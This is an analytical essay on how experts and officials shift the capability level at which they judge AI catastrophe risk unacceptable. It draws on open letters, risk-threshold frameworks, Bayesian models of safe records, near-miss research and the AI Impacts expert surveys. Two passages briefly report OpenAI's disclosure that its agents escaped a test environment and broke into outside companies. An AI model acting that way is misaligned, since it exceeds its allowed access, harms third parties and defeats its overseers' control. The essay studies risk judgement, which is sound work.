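# Measuring shifts in where experts and officials place the AI danger line

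## What the danger line is and how it can move

The danger line is the lowest level of AI capability at which a person or institution judges the risk of catastrophe to be unacceptable. Catastrophe means human extinction or a disaster of comparable size, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Researchers, company leaders and officials put the line in different places, and they sometimes move it. Drift is a sustained change in where a group puts the line. It is upward if the group comes to accept more capable systems and downward if it comes to accept only weaker ones. Repeated surveys, forecasting panels, companies' safety frameworks and government documents all provide some evidence about drift.

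### Four lines drawn in public

In February 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but did not release it. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a version with 117 million parameters instead, then one with 345 million in May and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI wrote, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and larger language models had come out since August.

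In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people signed its call for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025, the institute organised another statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Its signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely.

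In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems create their successors.

The capability that worried people rose from fluent text in 2019 to anything beyond GPT-4 in 2023 and superintelligence in 2025. It is doubtful that it rose again in 2026, when the concern was automated AI research. That is a much higher bar than GPT-4 but arguably a lower one than superintelligence, since many people expect automated AI research to come first and lead to superintelligence. Even the clearer rise from 2019 to 2025 is poor evidence of drift.

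Different people drew these lines. OpenAI made a decision about its own product; the institute gathered signatures from the general public, and later from scientists, religious leaders and celebrities; the 2026 signatories work for the companies whose pace is in question. Some people appear in more than one group. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak all signed in 2023, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists all three as signatories of the superintelligence statement. But a person could sign both without changing their mind, because supporting a six-month pause to write safety rules is compatible with supporting a lasting ban on a far stronger system.

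The aims differed as well. OpenAI's stated worry in 2019 was misuse of generated text, which falls well short of catastrophe, so GPT-2 marks a line of caution but hardly a danger line in the strict sense. The 2023 letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control. The 2026 statement does not call for any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. People may want the ability to pause to exist at a lower level of AI capability than the level at which they would use it.

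Meanwhile, the systems improved. The lines of 2019 and 2023 both sat at or just above the best model of the day. Someone who held every year that nobody should go beyond the current frontier would name a higher capability each time without changing their attitude. New systems also change what people discuss. In 2019, few people had any occasion to say where they stood on automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the July statement to a run of disclosures that began in April. These included Anthropic's disclosure that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and OpenAI's that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

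The danger line can move even when the word for it stays the same. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg Law describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans. A system that beat every human expert by a narrow margin would meet Hardin's definition but not Bloomberg Law's.

### The definition

Comparing lines over time requires something more exact. Let *c* stand for a level of AI capability. A person's conditional risk, written *R*(*c*), is the probability they give to catastrophe if someone builds AI of that capability and people use it. Their risk tolerance, *t*, is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The danger line *L* is then the smallest *c* at which *R*(*c*) reaches *t*:

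*L* = min { *c* : *R*(*c*) ≥ *t* }

The closest published method to this formula is in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). They advise an AI company to set a limit on acceptable risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The company uses this map to find the abilities at which the risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards reduced it. Those abilities become the company's capability thresholds, which trigger stronger protection or a halt. In the notation above, the company chooses *t*, estimates *R* and solves for *L*.

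Some other industries have explicit risk tolerances. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Many people may also have a middle range of AI risk that they accept reluctantly. If a survey makes them give a single number, they will pick a point in that range, and they may pick a different one the next year.

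AI lacks the accident statistics that aviation has. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. *R*(*c*) is therefore a belief, and the line describes the person who holds it. Beliefs can be compared only if they concern the same kind of catastrophe, over the same period, with the same extent of use and the same safeguards. A single capability level is also a simplification, because a system can be superb at mathematics and mediocre at running a business. Two people who name the same level may therefore picture different systems.

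### Three ways for the line to rise

Suppose a researcher has a tolerance of 10%. She puts the conditional risk at 4% for AI that does a day's work in software, 12% for AI that automates AI research, and 30% for superintelligence. Her line is therefore at AI that automates AI research. Three changes would move it up to superintelligence.

Her belief about the risk may fall, say from 12% to 8% for automated research, perhaps because capable systems have been used for years without disaster. Or her tolerance may rise to 15% while she still thinks the technology is as dangerous as before. Or she may think the technology itself is as dangerous as before but expect better monitoring and control to reduce the risk from 12% to 8%. All three changes put her line in the same place, so an interviewer who asked only where she drew it could not tell which had happened.

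Better safeguards and a belief that the technology itself is less dangerous both lower estimates of risk, so they are easy to confuse. Risk managers separate them by distinguishing inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes both concepts as standard in mature safety-critical industries. If the danger line rose because of safeguards, it should fall back when a developer drops them or an attacker defeats them, but losing safeguards is no reason to lower a line that rose because the technology itself came to look harmless. The 2025 superintelligence statement makes its ban explicitly conditional, since its signatories would lift it once scientists agreed on how to build superintelligence safely.

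Tolerance can move for reasons that have little to do with AI's dangers. A larger expected benefit or the presence of a rival may raise it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and believes this would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival would then build. If it lowered its estimate of the chance that China would go ahead from 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back. Its tolerance would have fallen even though it still saw a 10% chance of losing control.

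The danger line can also appear to rise when developers change the baseline against which they measure risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many AI developers now judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that the baseline may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Suppose each generation adds two percentage points of risk and a company objects only to an increase of three points over the last model. No generation breaks the rule, but after five of them the risk has grown by ten points, a gradual increase that Ziosi and colleagues compare to the boiling frog.

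GPT-2 is an early and harmless example. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale, and the full model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The difference between the full model and the medium-sized version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

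### Headline risk, timelines and general concern

Most published figures on AI catastrophe are estimates of headline risk, the overall probability of a catastrophe by some date, rather than of the danger line. Headline risk depends on both conditional risk and how soon capable AI arrives, so it can rise even while the danger line rises.

Take an official whose tolerance is 12%. At first she puts the conditional risk at some level of capability at 15%, which is more than she would accept, and she gives AI a 20% chance of reaching that level by 2040. A few years later she puts the conditional risk at 10% and the chance of reaching the level by 2040 at 60%. Multiplying the two numbers gives what this level contributes to her headline risk:

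- Before: 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%
- After: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%

Her headline risk from that level has doubled, from 3% to 6%. Yet her line has moved up, because she would now accept a system that she would have refused before. A reader who saw only the two headline figures would conclude that she had grown more alarmed. With the conditional risk at 10%, any chance of arrival above 30% would have given that impression. A person who comes to expect slower progress can just as easily report a lower headline risk while drawing the line at a weaker system.

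Only the 20% and the 60% in this calculation come from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some capability. Two people who both expect automated AI research in 2028 can disagree about whether anyone should allow it.

Expressions of general concern are vaguer still. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Such answers don't specify a level of AI capability or how much risk respondents would tolerate. Roussel and colleagues consider the poll alongside the 2023 open letter and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards, and infer that people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. The inference is weak where it rests on polls and letters, because most of these record opinion in only one year. They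 show that many people were worried in 2023, but the same question would have to be asked again to show that worry grew.

### Why rival states' lines matter

Roussel and colleagues care whether perceptions are rising because of an argument about restraint between rival states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, stumbling into war, and losing control of the technology. Only the third is new compared with earlier arms races. Losing control would harm the country that built the system as well as its rival, so fear of it can give each side a selfish reason to hold back, provided both sides feel it.

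Roussel and colleagues model this with two states, each of which either pauses or races toward superintelligence. If the winner of the contest has been racing, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, and both states then suffer a loss *C*, measured relative to the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the formulas imply that pausing is rational if the rival also pauses and *C* exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is rational only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause can hold but depends on trust.

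The model leaves out differences of belief between the two states, which Roussel and colleagues reserve for later work. Their formulas can be extended to include these differences by giving each state its own estimate of the chance that racing ends in loss of control. With *C* set at 3 and the speed advantage of racing unchanged, a state will match a rival's pause if its estimate is at least about 10%, but it will pause while a rival races only if its estimate is above about 30%. Two governments that both estimate 15% can sustain a pause. If one lowers its estimate to 8%, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will then race too, even though its own estimate is still 15%. The exact figures come from a toy model, but they show why an analyst would want separate estimates for each country rather than a world average.

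Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base restraint on sabotage instead. They expect a great power to disable any rival AI project that threatens it, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a rival endangers other states' survival whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control of a very powerful one. This deterrence would therefore partly hold even if officials came to worry less about loss of control, because they would still fear domination. It would still be dangerous for two governments to draw the line in different places, because one could believe its project was well short of the line while the other judged it already past and attacked.

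It is hard to tell from public positions how large such gaps are. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), President Trump answered that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, while Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Either reply could reflect a low estimate of the risk, a high tolerance for it, or simply distrust of the other side.

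### Where evidence about the line comes from

Several kinds of source provide evidence about the line, and each captures a different part of the formula. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about long-term risks in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using many of the same questions but a new sample each time. Forecasting panels return to the same people, which makes changes of mind easier to see. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one since June 2025, and prediction platforms let forecasters revise their numbers at any time. Much of what forecasters estimate is headline risk or timelines. Surveys of officials and national security specialists reach the people who would have to decide on restraint, but the questions are often about general concern. Company safety frameworks specify capability levels directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to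 publish such frameworks and, in the words of the UK government, to outline when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Government documents more often contain compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but useful as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. A government can therefore change its compute threshold without having changed its view of which capabilities are too dangerous.

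## What safe systems should teach about the danger line

People have used capable AI systems widely for several years without a catastrophe. That is evidence for placing the danger line higher, so a rising line doesn't by itself show that a group has grown careless. How far the line should rise depends on what people believed beforehand and on how soon a dangerous system would do visible harm.

### How far the line should rise

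Suppose that a single number can express capability, and that there is a true line, *T*, at which AI causes catastrophe. Unlike anyone's danger line, *T* is a fact about AI, and nobody knows its value. Suppose also, for the moment, that any system at or beyond *T* causes catastrophe as soon as people use it. If people have used systems of capability *c* and survived, *T* must be above *c*. A rational observer rules out every value of *T* up to *c* and scales up the probabilities of the remaining values until they again add to 100%. The result depends on the observer's prior, the probabilities they started with.

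Under a uniform prior, every value of *T* from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the expected true line is at 50. After safe use at 40, *T* must lie between 40 and 100, so the expected line moves to 70. This is good news, but the next step is more dangerous than the first was, because the same total probability now covers a shorter range. The chance that *T* lies within the next unit has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 60.

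Under an exponential prior, the risk of the next step never changes, and the expected line stays the same distance ahead. A Pareto prior has a much longer tail, so each safe step makes the next look safer. If its shape parameter is 2, the expected line is always at twice the highest level seen to be safe. An observer who has seen that 40 is safe expects the line at 80, but once developers reach 80 safely, she expects it at 160.

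| Prior for the true line | Expected true line after safety at 20, 40 and 60 | Risk per unit of the next step | Danger line of a person with a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 60, 70, 80 | 1/80, 1/60, 1/40 | 28, 46, 64 |
| Exponential, mean 50 | 70, 90, 110 | 1/50 throughout | 25, 45, 65 |
| Pareto, shape 2 | 40, 80, 120 | 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 | 21, 42, 63 |

The last column gives the cautious person's danger line, the capability at which the chance of having passed *T* reaches 10%. It hardly depends on the prior. As the best system in use goes from 20 to 60, her line rises by about 40 under all three priors, while the expected true line rises by 20 under the uniform prior and by 80 under the Pareto. Because she keeps her line slightly above the best system that has proved safe, she might have signed the 2023 open letter and then drawn a higher line in each later year.

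The same belief can imply that the danger line recedes or that it stays the same distance ahead, depending on the scale researchers use for capability. If *T* follows a Pareto distribution when they measure capability by training computation, it follows an exponential one when they count orders of magnitude of computation.

Economists have worked on this problem because climate policy also involves thresholds that nobody can locate in advance. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) model a policymaker who learns that the temperatures already reached are free of tipping points. They observe that the more of the range she explores safely, the more likely the threshold is to lie in what remains. They also allow for the possibility that no threshold is within reach. In the AI case, suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that there is no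 danger line and spreads the other 50% evenly from 0 to 100. If systems prove safe up to 40, the chance that there is no line rises to 62.5%, but the risk from the next one-point step also rises, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 160. She should therefore become more optimistic about AI as a whole and more worried about the next model. Using a later climate model, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) found in *Watch Your Step* that possible tipping points raise the best carbon tax more strongly as time goes on, even though the policymaker learns from each period.

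### Harm that comes late or by chance

A dangerous system might do no harm for a while. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a system now in use is beyond the true line, and that a system beyond the line causes a visible disaster with probability 10% each time people use it. After five safe uses, the chance that it is beyond the line is

0.2 × 0.9⁵ / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

Five safe uses lower the estimate only from 20% to about 13%, and it takes fifteen to bring it below 5%. If the chance of disaster per use is 1%, five safe uses leave the estimate at 19%. Popular AI models accumulate uses very quickly, but only uses in which a dangerous ability could cause harm count. Millions of safe answers to homework questions are little evidence of what would happen if the same model ran a laboratory's research.

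Delay causes a different difficulty, because the catastrophe may already be under way. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the situation to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the skater falls in only when the ice breaks. In their model nobody can hear the crack. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that some earlier step has triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. If *F*(*c*) is the prior probability that the true line lies below *c*, the highest level reached so far, and *p* is the prior probability of surviving to the present, then

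legacy = 1 − (1 − *F*(*c*)) / *p*

Without any delay, *p* equals 1 − *F*(*c*), so the legacy is zero and the observer can discard everything up to *c*, as before. With a delay, the length of the safe record matters. Suppose the prior is uniform, developers leap from 0 to 40, and a triggered catastrophe takes five years to arrive on average, with the same chance of arriving at any moment. The legacy is 35% after one quiet year and 8% after ten. The expected true line moves from 50 to 52 in the first year and reaches 66 after ten. If harm were instant, it would have moved to 70 immediately. A person with a 10% tolerance would have drawn her danger line at 10 before the leap. After one safe year she should draw it at 11, so she should still regard the system in use, at 40, as far too dangerous. After ten years she should draw it at 41.

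Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, reach the same conclusion by comparing two histories that end at the same level. Survival is strong evidence that the threshold still lies ahead if the rise happened long ago, but almost no evidence if the rise was sharp and recent. AI is much closer to the second history. If the harms in question are slow to appear, a safe year with this year's models should raise estimates of the danger line less than several safe years with GPT-4 did.

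A high legacy can make people more cautious or less. Liski and Salanié show that the best response depends on whether retreating would limit the damage. If it would, a planner who fears that a catastrophe is under way should cut back sharply at first, then go further again once a quiet period has reduced the legacy. If retreating would achieve little, the same fear is a reason to press on and enjoy the benefits while they last, which they call fatalism. Guillouet and Martimort find that good news that the threshold is still ahead can make a planner more careful, because there is still something to protect. People may therefore accept more capable AI because they have come to think it safe, or because they think it's too late to stop. Their estimates of conditional risk would be low in the first case and high in the second.

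### The calendar effect

Estimates of the risk by a fixed date can fall because time passes, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% every year. Asked in 2023 for the risk by 2100, she should answer 7.4%. Asked again in 2033, she should answer 6.5%, because ten of those years are over. If she had been asked about the next 100 years instead, she should have answered 9.5% both times.

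If the risk is spread evenly, the effect is small over short periods. Her answer would fall only from 7.4% to 7.1% between 2023 and 2026, so the passage of time alone can't explain a large drop between surveys a few years apart. It can explain a large drop if people expect the danger to come early. Someone who gave the same 7.4% in 2023, but placed five percentage points of it in the first ten years, should answer about 2.5% after those years pass safely, even if her view of AI hasn't changed.

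### The case that upward drift is complacency

The argument that a rising line shows complacency has four premises:

1. A group now accepts AI systems that it would once have refused.
2. The main change since then is that capable systems have operated without a catastrophe.
3. The absence of a catastrophe is no evidence about the danger of more capable systems.
4. People who relax a judgement about safety without evidence are complacent.

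If all four premises hold, the drift is complacency. But premise 3 is false for anyone who gave some probability to catastrophe at the levels already reached. Under the uniform prior, a system at 60 has a 60% chance of being beyond the true line, and learning that a system at 40 is safe lowers that chance to 33%. Premise 2 is also doubtful, because companies may have improved their safeguards and researchers may have learned how models work.

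A more careful critic would replace premise 3 with the claim that the safe record justifies some rise, but less than the one that took place. This claim is much harder to dismiss, but it is also harder to prove, because the justified rise depends on the prior, on how soon harm would appear and on how many uses really tested the system. Two people, one starting with a Pareto prior and the other with a uniform one, could both reason correctly from the same record and reach different conclusions about the next step.

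One defence of the original premise 3 relies on a selection effect. If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice, so survivors always look back on a safe history, however dangerous AI is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*, and concluded that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that would leave no observers.

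Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that this effect exists but argues that a second one cancels it. Imagine supervolcanoes that each have a 50% chance of ending life on Earth. If they erupt in 20% of generations, survivors will typically find eruptions in only about 11% of past generations, because no one survives to record the fatal ones. Taken alone, this is a reason to correct an observed 11% upward. But a world whose true rate is 11% is more than 120 times as likely as the 20% world to have any survivors after 100 generations, which is a reason to favor the lower rate. Thomas shows that with both effects included, the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate, just as the share of heads in a long run of coin flips is a good guide to the coin's bias.

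He illustrates the mistake with a fishing net that has six-inch holes. The net can't catch small fish, so the angler seems to learn nothing about them from the catch. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that anyone is alive to ask the question is evidence that fatal events are rare. Thomas's result assumes that a person told that eruptions have a chance *p* should expect one with probability *p*. He considers and rejects the objection that this assumption fails when the number of observers depends on the outcome.

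Even if Thomas were wrong, the selection effect could hide only disasters that leave no survivors. Many people would probably survive a permanent loss of control over AI, or an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and they would know it had happened. The absence of such events so far is therefore ordinary evidence, although it is weak where the harm would be slow.

### Near misses and normalized deviance

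Research on how people respond to luck supports the complacency argument more firmly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

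Those people felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from explicit reasoning. If the same applies to the danger line, someone could give the same conditional risk as before but accept a more capable system. To a researcher, this would look the same as a higher risk tolerance. A researcher who asked only for probabilities would miss the change.

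The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that escaping a storm without obvious damage made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

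Not every false alarm has this effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, but the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. None of this research measured judgements about AI, so although it makes complacency a plausible cause of drift, it cannot show how much drift complacency has caused.

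Organisations can relax their standards even when every decision seems reasonable to the people making it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how this happened before NASA lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, on flights before Challenger, and foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank before Columbia. Engineers noticed both problems, but after a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the fault. Eventually the damage became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return reinforced the belief that the flaw was acceptable, and each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

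The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, which was evidence that it did not usually fail. But a spacecraft with a 1 in 25 chance of destruction on each flight would complete 24 flights in a row about 38% of the time, so the record could not show that the shuttle was safe enough to justify treating it as a routine vehicle, as NASA did. Nor did the record show that the erosion was harmless, because erosion was a fault in its own right and engineers did not understand why it happened.

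However, the shuttle cases are a biased sample. Investigators spent months on O-rings because Challenger exploded. No commission writes a report when an organisation relaxes a rule and turns out to have been right, as OpenAI did when it released the full GPT-2. Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to everything negative and hides the mistakes people avoided. She explains how a group can drift into danger through a series of sensible-looking steps, but not how often groups that take such steps are wrong.

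### Telling learning from complacency

People have learned from safe systems only if their estimates of conditional risk fall. If danger lines rise while those estimates stay the same, people have become more tolerant of risk or merely feel safer. Fatalists would report a high conditional risk and still want to proceed.

A safe record should lower estimates of risk most for levels of capability that people have used heavily for years, and for harms that would have appeared quickly. It should lower them less for systems that nobody has tried, and under a uniform prior the next step in capability should look riskier than before. If people become equally relaxed about tested and untested systems, or about fast and slow harms, the safe record can't be the whole reason. Where harm may be delayed, people who learn from the record should become more concerned after a leap in capability, then less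 concerned as time passes without harm, so it is hard to justify raising the line in the same month as a new model's release by pointing to that model's safety.

Incidents may be the best test of whether people are learning or becoming complacent, because the two often lead to opposite reactions. If the person whose estimate fell from 20% to 13% over five safe uses then sees a near miss that is three times as likely if the system is beyond the true line, her estimate should rise to about 31%, well above the original 20%. After OpenAI's 2026 disclosure about its escaped agents, a learner who thought such an escape more likely in a world of dangerous AI should have lowered her line, even though no catastrophe followed. A learner who thought harmless and dangerous systems equally likely to escape had no reason to move hers. Anyone who was reassured by the lack of a catastrophe would be judging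 by the outcome, like the participants who gave the lucky manager full marks.

Whether people keep testing after the line moves is also informative. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff, but Vaughan reports that a run of successful missions later helped justify cutting them again. Georgetown's McDonough School of Business describes a similar pattern in its account of an airline study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, in which success made organisations complacent and they searched less for ways to improve. A company that raised its line because of evidence has good reason to keep collecting evidence, particularly when each new model goes beyond the range where the old evidence applies.

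## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

To find out whether years of safe use have lowered people's estimates of risk, an analyst needs answers to the same question from before and after those years. For AI researchers, the main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Its forerunner, a poll of experts that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under ESPAI's stricter definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", so the older poll doesn't belong in the same series.

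### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues and draws up a new list each time, so ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, not a panel. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find from six venues. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

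The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid giving people worried about catastrophe a special reason to take part. Respondents could claim $50, or have it donated to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. Grace and colleagues first piloted the payment with about a thousand researchers, alongside an unpaid group of the same size, and extended it to everyone when the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate.

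Most questions go to a random subset of respondents. This keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts word the same question differently for different people. Because respondents receive a version at random, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording. For example, half of the respondents give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, while the other half give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

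Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Fitting and averaging both require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace and colleagues get 2061 from the 2016 answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves.

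Almost all of the 2023 questions match those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) offers a horizon of 40 years, while other questions about dates offer 50. This difference was a mistake in an earlier round, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the answers would remain comparable.

### The answers from 2016 to 2023

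Four questions concern catastrophe. Everyone receives a conditional question, in which they assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also receives one of three questions that begin "What probability do you put on" and name a possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control question. The 100-year question adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one.

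| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Conditional question: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| General question: "future AI advances" | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
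| Loss-of-control question: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 100-year question: "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

No median moved between rounds, but the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did. It hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the shift was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001).

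The published series appears to stop there. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and still did in June 2026. ESPAI therefore does not yet show how researchers responded to the models of the past three years, when AI advanced fastest.

### What a steady median can hide

The conditional question comes close to measuring *R*(*c*), the conditional risk, at one fixed level of capability. Respondents assume that HLMI exists, so their answers shouldn't depend on when they expect it. The question also has no deadline, so the calendar effect can't lower the answers as years pass. Researchers came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner, but their median estimate of its danger stayed at 5%. This is good evidence that conditional risk did not shift greatly when timelines did.

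A median that stays at 5% is weaker evidence against a moderate shift, because people favour round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them said 5%. As long as the middle respondent is in this group, the median stays at 5% even if other respondents change their answers.

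The share who gave at least 10%, however, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. With samples of this size, a ten-point fall in the share is more than four times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

Suppose every researcher had a risk tolerance of 10%. Anyone who gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then place the danger line at or below HLMI. Taken at face value, the answers imply that 48% of researchers placed it there in 2022 and 38% in 2023, so the line would have drifted upward for a tenth of the field in little more than a year.

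Dropouts from the 2022 survey may explain part of the fall between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the conditional question, because many had abandoned the survey by then. In 2023, 2,704 of 2,778 answered it. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than those who carried on, the 2022 figures were too high. In the extreme case, where all of them would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, and the share giving at least 10% would have been 36%. Dropouts could thus account for up to two-thirds of the fall in the mean and all of the fall in the share. Nobody knows how they would have answered, but it is unlikely that all of them would have answered 0%.

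The results from the other questions are inconclusive. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean rose by half a point on the general question and fell by about one point on the loss-of-control question, but only 149 and 162 people, respectively, answered these in 2022. Allowing for sampling error, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four on the general question, and from a fall of nearly six to a rise of three on the loss-of-control question.

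Some of the fall in estimates of catastrophe may reflect researchers finding extreme outcomes of either kind less likely, rather than feeling reassured. Grace and colleagues observe that in 2023 respondents put slightly less probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median for extremely good outcomes had already halved, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for extremely bad ones did not change.

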